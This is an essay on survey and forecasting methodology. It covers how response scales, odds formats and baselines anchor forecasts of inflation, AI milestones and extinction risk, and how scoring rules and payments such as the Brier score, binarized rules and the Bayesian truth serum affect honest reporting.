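The −0.3 percent figure is less reliable than the others. The lowest scale put every positive rate of inflation in a single open-ended bin, so the average depends on what the analysts assumed about that bin. The chance of falling prices does not depend on that assumption, and it differs by a factor of twelve.

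Stretching the scale made people look less certain. When the bins were twice as wide, the average standard deviation of a person's forecast rose from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points, because people used about six bins on average whatever the width. Someone who expects inflation between 0 and 8 percent needs three bins on the standard scale and only one on a scale four times as wide, but respondents did not adjust in this way. Dividing the range from −2 to 2 percent into more bins also raised the average probability people gave it, from 13 to 20 percent.

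Germany's central bank repeated two of the tests with more than 4,000 households and found effects of similar size. Moving the scale up by four points lowered the average probability that households gave to falling prices from 7.1 to 3.7 percent.

A form about an AI milestone could easily have the same problem. Respondents will probably give earlier dates on a form with five bins before 2040 and one after than on a form with one before and five after. If the bins are 20 years wide instead of 10, respondents may also seem less sure. A reader therefore needs to know what the bins were to judge from the answers how uncertain AI researchers are.

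The American participants then gave a single best forecast of inflation, and moving the bins had no significant effect on it. If they had taken the bins as a hint about inflation, this forecast should have shifted too. The bins seem to have mostly changed how people reported their beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves.

Lowering the scale moved the average forecast by 5.9 points, while raising it by the same amount moved it by only 2.6. Becker and colleagues see this as some evidence that respondents took the scale as a hint. People who already expected inflation of about 6 percent would have had more reason to change their answer on the low scale, which was further from their own view. But the comparison relies on the doubtful figure of −0.3 percent, so the steady best forecasts are better evidence.

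People with more education, more financial literacy or knowledge of the Federal Reserve's inflation target were mostly no less sensitive to the scale than others. With only about 100 people per scale, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in sensitivity, but it gives no reason to think that informed respondents are unaffected.

### Percentages, odds and the chance of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it asked the public about human extinction. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chances of global catastrophes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster 1 percent.

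For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5 percent. The tournament report also describes a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, who this time first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds. The examples included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X chance".

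| Event before 2100 | Median, percentages | Median, odds with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By the second method, the typical respondent thought human extinction this century less likely than a given baby becoming president.

The institute changed both the way of writing a probability and the examples beside the question, so either could explain the drop. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are rarely tiny, so 1 percent may feel like the natural way to say "very unlikely". They see odds used for much smaller chances, such as winning a lottery. But examples that mention lightning and presidents may also suggest that the answer should be similarly small. The result also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe.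 Some respondents may have had no particular number in mind and only wanted to say that extinction was possible but very unlikely.

In the comments on the announcement, one reader blamed the percentages, while another thought the rare examples mattered more. The second reader proposed a good test. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning. The other would see odds with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car accident. Low estimates from the first group would mean the examples were to blame, and low estimates from the second would mean the format was. A survey could also add a group for each format with no examples, to measure the effect of the everyday ones.

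### Would experts move as much?

An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself. Most of the experts had already thought about these risks, so the question was less likely to influence their answers. The forecasters with strong records were used to working with probabilities, so a switch from percentages to odds was less likely to confuse them.

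The critic agreed with both points but replied that the public's estimates had dropped by six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller drop could still be large. If the experts' estimates fell by four orders of magnitude and the forecasters' by three, the tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI would fall from 3 percent to about 1 in 330,000 among experts, and from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000 among forecasters. Both groups would have moved much less than the public, but the eightfold gap between them would have disappeared.

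The economic experiments offer some support to each side. In the HRS, people who had already stated the value of their home resisted the anchor, as the employee's argument predicts. In the inflation experiment, knowing more about the economy hardly helped people resist it. Perhaps people resist anchors because they have already settled on a number, rather than because they know the subject. If so, an anchor should have little effect on someone who has argued in public for years about the risk of extinction from AI. But it could sway the typical ESPAI respondent, who publishes on machine learning and may never have put a number on that risk, nearly as much as it sways the public. Settling this would require an experiment on AI researchers.

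Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

This problem affects milestone forecasts less when the probabilities are near the middle of the scale. If a researcher gives a 50 percent chance by 2047, the true belief can't be more than twice as high, and someone who believed the chance was 1 in a million would be unlikely to answer 50 percent. The problem is worse for the early part of the curve, where probabilities are small. Asked about the chance of full automation within two years, one person may write 1 percent and another 1 in 100,000 while meaning much the same thing.

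### Today's figure beside the question

LEAP gives respondents current or past values for many of the quantities they forecast. For the share of work hours assisted by AI, it gave a baseline of 2 percent. Murphy and colleagues later replaced this with 4.1 percent, the midpoint of the revised source's range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent. The median expert had already forecast 18 percent for 2030, and the median member of the public 10 percent.

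A baseline gives respondents information they need. Without one, some might think the share was already 20 percent, and others might count every hour an AI tool was open on the screen. Their forecasts would differ because of what they believed about the present. But the baseline can also act as an anchor, and a low figure may hold down the forecasts of people who have no firm view.

It is therefore hard to say what the experts would have forecast if they had seen 4.1 percent. The answer depends on how they used the 2 percent:

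| Use of the 2% baseline | Forecast for 2030 with a 4.1% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 18% |
| Added 16 percentage points to it | about 20% |
| Felt the same pull as in the spending experiment (*w* = 0.24) | about 21% |
| Multiplied it by nine | about 37% |

The report's abstract describes 18 percent as roughly four times the current level. This is correct for the revised baseline, but the experts saw a baseline of 2 percent and were forecasting a ninefold increase. Someone who reads only the abstract may think the experts expected much slower growth than they did.

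Randomising the baseline would show how much it affects answers. The source gives a low estimate of 1.6 percent and a high estimate of 6.6 percent, so the organisers don't have to make up figures. They could show the low estimate to a random quarter of respondents and the high estimate to another quarter, labelling each as the low or high estimate. Any difference between the two groups' answers would combine the effects of information and anchoring.

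To separate them, the organisers could tell the other half that a computer will pick a number at random. It would pick 1.6 for some and 6.6 for the others. Before making a forecast, each respondent would say whether the share in 2030 will be above or below that number. A random number contains no information about AI, so any difference between these groups would be due to anchoring.

Suppose the median forecasts are 15 and 30 percent with the labelled estimates, and 17 and 20 percent with the random numbers. The labelled estimates double the forecast, while the random numbers raise it by about 18 percent. On a logarithmic scale, anchoring would account for a little under a quarter of the total effect, and information for the rest. This assumes that a random number shifts forecasts by anchoring as much as a number that respondents take seriously. If it shifts them less, the calculation understates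 anchoring.

LEAP's first report had 339 experts, or about 85 per group, which may be too few to detect a small difference. The institute could try the design on the public first. It could also withhold the baseline from some respondents and, once the 2030 figure is known, check whether those who saw it made better forecasts. A baseline that anchors people may still be worth showing if it corrects larger errors than it introduces.

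### Whether payment would help

Whether paying people for accuracy would reduce anchoring depends on which of the three explanations applies. If people stop adjusting too soon because thinking is tiring, payment should make them adjust further. If the number has brought a one-sided set of facts to mind, thinking harder about those facts may not help. If respondents treat the number as a hint, payment gives them more reason to follow it, because they want to use every clue.

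The inflation experiment can't show whether carelessness is the main cause of anchoring, because everyone who completed it received a flat £1, however good the forecast. A survey could test this by randomizing both the anchor and the payment, so that half of each anchor group earns a bonus under a scoring rule. If the answers of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differ as much with the bonus as without it, carelessness is not the main cause. Until organisers have such evidence for AI questions, they shouldn't count on payment to offset a badly chosen number.

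### Protections, from the best supported to the least

The best-supported way to keep a scale from pulling answers is to ask for the respondent's own forecast first and build the scale around it. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2024), in *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales*, tested this in the German central bank's household survey. Everyone first gave a single forecast of inflation. A random 40 percent then saw bins centred on their own forecast, and the rest saw standard bins centred on zero. The correlation between a person's single forecast and the average implied by their bin probabilities was 0.93 with personal bins and 0.29 with standard bins. The share of people who used an open-ended bin fell from 32 to 10 percent, and respondents did not find the task harder. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, report that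 better-placed scales improved answers in two randomized experiments.

Agreement between two answers doesn't show that either is accurate. Respondents still tend to put probability near the middle of the scale, which is now their own forecast. The standard deviations also fell by more than a quarter, perhaps partly because the narrowest bins were now around each person's forecast. In an AI survey, personal bins would stop the organisers' choice of dates from influencing the answers, but they could make people look too sure of their first guess.

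Randomizing the anchor lets analysts measure its pull and correct the overall result, though it doesn't keep any individual answer from being pulled. Hurd, writing alone and with colleagues, recommends it for questions about money for this reason. It also keeps anchoring from distorting trends if the organisers use the same set of anchors in every round. For an AI milestone, they could randomly vary the date at which the bins begin or the order in which the years appear. Smith added that the anchors should vary around what each respondent is likely to believe, since analysts learn little about the pull of plausible numbers from far-fetched ones.

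Surveys should collect each respondent's private forecast before showing any group figures. The evidence for this is indirect. People in the HRS who had already stated a value for their home resisted the anchor, and respondents who have already entered a forecast should be in a similar position when they see the panel's median. For AI, the tournament gave participants background material before they forecast that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 percent, so nobody can tell how much the list influenced their forecasts. A survey designed to help people learn from one another can still show them the group's answers and allow revisions, as long as it saves the first forecast.

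There is a good reason to ask for extremes first, but less evidence for doing so. Before asking for any probabilities, the interviewer asks for the earliest and latest dates the respondent thinks possible. This brings to mind reasons for both early and late arrival, and the software can use the two dates to choose the years for the later questions. Dominitz and Manski used this method for household income in the 1990s, but they warned against treating the two answers as true limits. A person who says "2030 at the earliest" may still see a small chance of 2028, so the form should allow answers outside the range. The two dates can also become anchors, though at least they come from the respondent.

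The evidence for removing examples from the scale is the weakest, because the institute's test with odds also changed the format. Leaving out examples that resemble the forecast does little harm, but people who are not used to probabilities may need some help. Researchers who borrow the HRS rain examples for an AI survey could show half the respondents only the 10 percent example and the other half only the 80 percent example, then check whether the two groups' forecasts differ.

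## Paying for accuracy when the outcome will be known

Organisers who ask about next year's benchmark scores can wait for the results and pay respondents according to how close their forecasts came. They hope this will make respondents think harder and say what they believe, but some payment formulas that look fair reward people for misstating their beliefs.

Suppose a survey pays $100 for each forecast, minus a dollar for every percentage point between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 100 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher who believes the chance is 30 percent, and says so, earns $58 on average (0.3 × $30 + 0.7 × $70). If she says 0 percent instead, she earns $70 on average, so she does better by hiding her uncertainty.

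A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving people their best expected score when they state what they believe. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) write in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that meteorologists developed the first such rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters. Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully.

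### Why squaring the error makes honesty pay

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which squares the error. If a respondent states a probability *q*, the loss is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the respondent actually believes. The expected loss is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The respondent can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from uncertainty about the event. The other term is the loss from misreporting. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the respondent does best by reporting their true belief, whatever it is.

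Under the same formula, a small lie costs the researcher little. Suppose the survey pays $100 × (1 − loss), and the researcher again believes the probability is 30 percent.

| Stated probability | Expected payment | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $79.00 | none |
| 35% | $78.75 | $0.25 |
| 40% | $78.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $4.00 |
| 80% | $54.00 | $25.00 |

With $100 at stake on a single question, misstating a probability by 20 percentage points lowers the expected payment by $4, and misstating it by five points lowers it by 25 cents. Any smooth proper scoring rule penalizes small misstatements only slightly, because the expected payment is flat at its peak.

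The payment rule also gives researchers little reason to work harder on their forecasts. Suppose an hour's reading would move a researcher's belief from 30 percent to either 20 or 40, with equal chances. Her expected payment would rise by the square of the change, 0.1² × $100 = $1. Under this rule, a survey would need very large stakes to make careful research worth an expert's time.

The incentive is weakest for rare events. A respondent who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million, but says 1 percent, loses one cent. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a respondent gave to what happened, penalises giving too low a probability to an event that then occurs far more heavily. But a respondent who said zero would owe an infinite amount if the event occurred, so organisers have to cap the loss, and near the cap respondents may do better by misreporting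 their beliefs.

### The rule for quantiles

LEAP usually asks for quantiles of a quantity instead of the probability of an event, so it needs a different scoring formula. Murphy and colleagues use a score that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point by which the answer is too high and 0.25 for each point by which it is too low.

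To see why this works, imagine raising an answer *r* by one small step. If the outcome lies below *r*, the step adds 0.75 per point to the loss. If the outcome lies above, it saves 0.25. Let *F*(*r*) be the respondent's probability that the outcome falls below *r*. The expected change per point is

0.75*F*(*r*) − 0.25(1 − *F*(*r*)) = *F*(*r*) − 0.25.

So the respondent does best by raising the answer *r* until *F*(*r*) reaches 25 percent, at which point *r* is by definition the 25% quantile. For any other quantile, its percentage replaces the 25.

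Suppose a respondent thinks the best FrontierMath score in 2030 is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, so her 25% quantile is 50. If she answers 50 and the result is 70, she loses 0.25 × 20, or 5 points. If the result is 40, she loses 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 points, although she was only half as far off. By her own forecast, she would lose an average of 3.75 points by answering 50, and 5 points by answering either 40 or 60.

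LEAP scores single-number forecasts by their squared error, so a respondent's best answer is the mean of their probability distribution. In the scenario question, the respondent described earlier gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance and expects 90 percent of panelists to call progress rapid if it is, and 20 percent if it isn't. That respondent's best answer is 36 percent. If LEAP had instead penalised the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer would have been the median, 20 percent.

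In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for experimenters, Healy recommends avoiding questions about percentages of people because a belief about a percentage is an entire distribution. Healy would instead ask for the probability that one randomly chosen person does the thing in question. The LEAP question would then have a single right answer for this respondent, 36 percent, and the organisers could score it by picking a panelist at random.

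### When the theory fails

The derivations assume that respondents want the highest expected payment. Risk aversion can move answers towards 50 percent, because under the Brier score that answer pays $75 whatever happens. For example, suppose a researcher's satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, so that each extra dollar matters less. If she believes the probability is 30 percent, she maximizes her expected satisfaction by reporting about 35 percent.

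Respondents may also have other money riding on the outcome. If a milestone would cost a researcher her job, she may value an extra dollar twice as much in a world where it arrives. She then does best by stating

2*p* ÷ (2*p* + 1 − *p*),

which is 46 percent when she believes 30. A researcher with shares in an AI company has the opposite reason to shade the forecast, because the payment is worth less to her if the company does well. Probably few people would go to this trouble over a small survey payment, but the survey can ask about such interests and check whether the answers differ. Some LEAP panelists decline questions on which they have inside information. That costs the panel some knowledge, but it keeps people from collecting prizes for what they learned at work.

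Prizes for the best few forecasters cause a more serious problem, because even with a proper scoring rule, people may do better by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a hundred people compete for one prize on a single question, and all of them believe the chance is 30 percent. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a 1 percent chance of the prize. If one person says 29 percent instead, they win outright if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 70 percent chance. Once others see this, standing out takes a bigger exaggeration, and some people will do better by reporting more than 30 percent. Murphy and colleagues cite the decision theorists Lichtendahl and Winkler, who showed in 2007 that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts.

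Asking more questions helps if the outcomes are unrelated, because a contestant who exaggerates on all of them will usually be wrong on some. But AI milestones may well arrive early or late together, so a contestant who answers every question as if progress will be rapid has a fair chance of finishing first if it is. Another contestant can answer as if progress will stall, and an analyst would mistake the two sets of answers for a disagreement between experts.

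Organisers can keep a single prize and still reward honesty by raising each person's chance of winning in line with their score, as in the mechanisms that Witkowski and colleagues propose. Forecasters then gain nothing by exaggerating. The drawback is that a weaker forecaster will sometimes win, which may annoy the participant who had the best score.

### Paying in chances instead of dollars

Rewarding accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize is also a way around risk aversion. Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed such a scheme in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. In the simplest version, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the respondent wins if their Brier loss is smaller than that number. A loss of 0.25 therefore gives a 75 percent chance of winning. Because the prize is the same for everyone and respondents can only win or lose, a cautious person has no intermediate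 payment to prefer, and anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report what they believe.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's answers came closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than when the payment itself varied with the squared error. Experimental economists soon came to favour the rule, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. If the prize is worth twice as much to the researcher when the milestone arrives, she still does best by saying 46 percent.

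Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 3 in 10, and then asked them for the chance that it had selected the red urn. The correct answer was the number the students had just been given, so any other answer needed explaining. Each student did this ten times with various probabilities, and could win $8 for a guess that the experimenters chose for payment.

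About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All of them learned that they would have the best chance of the prize if they gave their most accurate guess. In the version with full information, they also read how the rule worked, saw their chances of winning change as they moved a slider, and got a report on those chances after each round. For a student who knew that the chance of red was 30 percent, the choices included these:

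| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 40% | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The screen showed the two middle columns but not the last one. A student who moves from 30 to 40 percent loses seven points if the urn is blue and gains 13 if it is red. Because blue is more than twice as likely, the move lowers the expected score, but by only one point. It looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets those odds.

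Many students made that trade. The figures below are shares of answers that differed from the probability on the screen.

| What students learned about payment | All answers | When the true chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full information and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
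| Only that accurate answers give the best chance | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

Only 15 percent of the students with full information gave the right answer in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who were told only that accuracy was best. The average wrong answer under full information was off by about 17 points. When the true chance was not 50 percent, 28 percent of answers under full information erred towards 50, compared with 6 percent when students had no figures.

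Danz and colleagues had several reasons to blame the figures for the errors. In another version, students saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their error rate rose from 22 percent in the first two rounds to 34 percent in the last two. The experimenters also showed 162 people the list of paired winning chances without asking for a probability, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. One student explained their preference for 50 percent: "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

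Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, because the students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their errors. The calculator removed most of the pull towards the middle but not the errors, so difficulty in combining the two chances explains only part of the problem. When Danz and colleagues tried a payment that varied with the squared error, the figures again raised the error rate, from 26 to 39 percent.

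The task is artificial, because nobody has to think hard about a probability that is already on the screen. But the students also made harder guesses, after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn, and the pattern was similar. When the evidence didn't settle the matter, 11.6 percent of those guesses were exactly 50 percent with full information, against 2.9 percent without figures.

An error of this kind can hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of gender and competition, in which participants added numbers under a time limit and estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among participants who didn't see the payment figures, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. The gap was four points among those who saw the figures, and could have been due to chance. Displaying payoffs this way in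 an AI survey might similarly make experts and the public appear to agree when they don't.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This makes an analysis error unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. According to its abstract, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, looks at earlier experiments by other teams and concludes that the most popular methods of paying for beliefs do not work on real people as they should.

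### Payment against no payment

The urn experiment compares ways of explaining a payment that every participant could earn. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) also included people who were simply asked what they thought and got nothing extra for accuracy. The other participants faced either the binarized rule or the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which the computer offers to swap the respondent's bet on the event for a lottery with a randomly drawn chance of winning. The swap goes ahead only if that chance is higher than the probability the respondent stated.

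The swap method is appealing because misreporting a belief can leave a person with the worse gamble. Someone who believes 30 percent but says 50 would miss a lottery with a 40 percent chance of winning and keep a bet they give a 30 percent chance. Even so, this misreport lowers their chance of winning by only two percentage points on average, half as much as under the binarized rule.

People who were simply asked gave the most accurate answers. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, and the swap method also did worse than simply asking, though by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. Skill with probabilities helped people under the swap method but not under the binarized rule. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an earlier comparison by two of the same researchers, found no difference in average accuracy between payment methods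 and a flat fee. Neither study offers much evidence that a payment formula will improve the answers of people recruited online.

However, in such experiments the researchers supply the information that determines the right probability. Forecasters have to find information themselves, and paying them for accuracy may help. For *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one group that its five most accurate members would each win $100, and another group that five winners would be picked at random.

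| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Forecasters with strong records | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average. The prize for accuracy lowered the median error by about a fifth of a standard deviation, too much to attribute to chance. Participants who could win it also tended to consult more sources.

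Murphy and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that proper scoring rules improve forecasts. It is good evidence that some kind of accuracy incentive helps, but it didn't test a proper rule in the strict sense, because only the top five won anything. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the money. A participant's average share of the prizes was little more than a dollar in either group, and the random-prize group knew that nobody would score their forecasts. Perhaps the other group took more care simply because they knew that someone would check. The 17 forecasters with strong records did much better than either group, so a survey with a limited budget may gain more from choosing its forecasters well than from rewarding accuracy.

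### When paid respondents look up the answer

A payment may also change what respondents do before they answer. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, ran experiments in a representative online survey that asked people about average earnings by type of degree and public spending on schools. They offered a random part of the sample money for accurate answers.

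Grewenig and colleagues found that paying for accuracy made no difference to people's beliefs about earnings. It did improve answers on school spending, but the answers bunched in a way that suggested people had looked the figure up. To check, the researchers encouraged people in another experiment to use a search engine, without paying for accuracy, and got very similar results. They conclude that paying for accuracy may increase effort but risks prompting people to look up answers online.

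Paying for accuracy can lead respondents to look up answers. This is a nuisance in a survey of public beliefs, which ends up measuring the quality of search engines, but it's partly what the organisers of a forecasting survey are paying for. An AI researcher who looks up the latest FrontierMath score before forecasting the next one is doing the job properly. But nobody can look up the score for 2030, and the nearest substitute is somebody else's forecast. If accuracy payments lead half the panel to consult the same prediction site, the forecasts may improve while the panel becomes less useful as an independent source. Asking respondents which sources they used is easy and would show whether this is happening.

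### What ESPAI and LEAP pay for

If ESPAI pays respondents at all, it pays them only for taking part. Murphy and colleagues count it among the surveys whose payments did not depend on accuracy. This was a reasonable choice, because ESPAI's definitions don't specify who judges whether a milestone has been reached, and its main questions are about dates that may be decades away. But it means ESPAI relies on respondents' goodwill for both effort and honesty.

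LEAP pays for participation too, and more generously than most surveys:

| Group | Payment per survey | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Forecasters with strong records | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the public | $8.00 | 29 minutes |

An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year gets $2,000. At the median completion time, that is about $227 an hour. The forecasters with strong records get about $56 an hour and spend twice as long on each survey. This suggests that interest in forecasting has a large effect on how long people spend, but the two groups differ in too many ways to conclude that pay has no effect.

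On top of these payments, LEAP offers prizes for accuracy and for the best reasons given in writing. People and language models judge the reasons, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that nobody can tailor their answers to them. The institute adjusts the forecast scores so that a hard question, or one measured in billions of dollars, doesn't dominate the total. This is harmless in principle, since adding a constant to a score or dividing the score by a constant doesn't change which answer is best.

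The weak point is how LEAP converts scores into prizes. Murphy and colleagues correctly describe the Brier score, the quantile score and squared error as proper. They also acknowledge in a footnote that panelists may lose the incentive to be truthful if payments don't rise in proportion to accuracy, and they leave the full prize formula to later updates. Panelists should be honest if LEAP divides its prize money in proportion to scores, but they have a reason to exaggerate if it gives large sums to the few at the top, even when the scoring rule is proper.

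According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, the Social Science Prediction Platform offers researchers who forecast study results $200 for completing a second six-month stage, and a further $300 to those in the top accuracy tier. This gives forecasters just below the top-tier cutoff a strong incentive to take risks with their forecasts, and gives those well above it a reason to be cautious.

### What to pay for, and how much to explain

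Most of the money should go to participation fees. The evidence that paying for accuracy improves forecasts comes mainly from one experiment, and calculations show that affordable stakes give experts little financial reason to refine their answers. A participation fee at least brings in busy people who would otherwise not reply, and it doesn't distort their answers.

A modest accuracy payment is still worth adding for questions that will resolve within a year or two, mainly because it tells respondents that somebody will check their answers. Every respondent's payment, or chance of a prize, should rise in proportion to their score. A survey with five such questions could pay up to $10 on each. Misstating a belief by 20 points would then cost only 40 cents, but no respondent could gain by exaggerating. A public ranking of the best forecasters might motivate people more than the $10, though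 it could again tempt them to gamble for first place.

The instructions should be short. In the urn experiment, students who read a brief description of the rule made hardly more errors than those who heard only that accuracy was best, while those who saw the winning chances for every answer made far more. An AI survey could say:

> When the outcome is known, we will pay you more the closer your forecast was to it. You will earn the most, on average, by giving the probability you actually believe.

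A link to the exact formula should follow, since AI researchers may want to check the claim and have little reason to trust a survey that hides its payment rule. Few people will follow the link. When Danz and colleagues offered the details on request at the end of the session, one student in 60 asked for them. The linked page can give the formula and the proof that honesty is best, but the survey itself should not show a table of payments beside the slider. The organisers may say that honesty is best only if it is true, so a survey that pays the top five cannot use this wording.

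These recommendations rest on studies of students and online recruits, and AI researchers may respond differently. LEAP could test this by paying a random half of its panel for accuracy and the other half a fixed fee equal to the average accuracy payment, while telling everyone that it will score their forecasts. Any difference between the halves would then be due to tying pay to accuracy, not to the scoring. With 339 experts, the test would probably miss an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. The 1,400 members of the public would be enough to detect it, so LEAP could start with them.

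## Motives and payments when the outcome is decades away

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 24 years after the survey. Organisers could promise to pay for accuracy once the outcome is known, but by then many respondents will have retired and some will have died. Organisers therefore need either a way to reward careful answers now or a reason to trust unrewarded ones.

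### What a distant payment is worth

At 5 percent interest, $31 saved today grows to about $100 in 24 years. A respondent who can earn that rate should therefore value a promise of $100 at

$100 ÷ 1.05²⁴ ≈ $31.

If she thinks there is only an even chance that the organisers will still have the money and be able to find her, the promise is worth $15.50. Her incentive to be honest shrinks in proportion. In the earlier example with $100 at stake, a researcher who believed 30 percent but reported 50 percent lowered her expected payment by $4. If the payment is 24 years away, the same misstatement lowers it by $1.24 in today's money, or by 62 cents if she also thinks there is only an even chance of being paid.

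Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. He notes that a proper scoring rule still favours honesty even if there is only a chance that someone will apply it. Delay alone therefore weakens the incentive to answer honestly but does not distort it, provided the organisers pay on one fixed date.

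Paying respondents as soon as each question resolves distorts their answers. Suppose they are asked whether a milestone will arrive by 2047. A yes might resolve after ten years, when a $100 payment is worth $61 in today's money, but a no resolves only after the full 24 years, when the same payment is worth about half that. Respondents therefore gain by overstating the chance that the milestone will arrive.

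The distortion is greatest when one of the outcomes would prevent payment. Suppose a respondent believes the probability of human extinction is *p* and states *q*. She can collect only if people survive, so her expected reward under the Brier score is proportional to (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²), which is highest when *q* is zero, whatever the value of *p*.

Some milestones may never be settled without dispute, because even an expert panel could disagree about whether machines do every task better than people.

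### Paying people to match

Peer-based scoring avoids the wait for the outcome by comparing each answer with other respondents' answers. The simplest version rewards respondents whose answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game that showed two players the same picture and gave them points if they typed the same label. The game gave researchers a cheap supply of labelled images.

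Rewarding people for matching each other's answers works badly when one person knows more than the others. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because the other player probably won't recognise the species. An AI researcher who has seen unpublished results would have the same reason to give the conventional date instead of the one she believes.

### The Bayesian truth serum

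In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed a formula that can reward people for holding a minority view. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each of the possible answers. Someone who picks answer *k* scores

log(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

The first term compares *x*ₖ, the share of respondents who picked *k*, with *g*ₖ, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. It is positive when *k* is more common than predicted. The second term, weighted by *α*, compares the respondent's prediction *y*ⱼ with the actual share *x*ⱼ for every answer *j*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

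The formula relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a large panel answers yes or no to whether high-level machine intelligence will exist by 2047. Everyone starts out believing it equally likely that 40 percent or 10 percent of the panel leans towards yes. A panelist who leans towards yes raises the probability of the first case to 80 percent, since 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and predicts that (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 10) = 34 percent will say yes. A panelist who leans towards no lowers the probability of the first case to 40 percent and predicts that 22 percent will say yes.

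If 40 percent do say yes, the geometric mean of the predictions for yes is about 26 percent, so a yes answer earns log(40/26.2), or 0.42. The other scores for the first term follow in the same way:

| Answer | Score if 40% lean yes | Score if 10% lean yes | Average expected by someone who leans yes | Average expected by someone who leans no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
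| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of panelist expect to do better by answering honestly. The panelist who leans towards yes expects to be in the minority, so a payment for matching other panelists' answers would have led her to say no.

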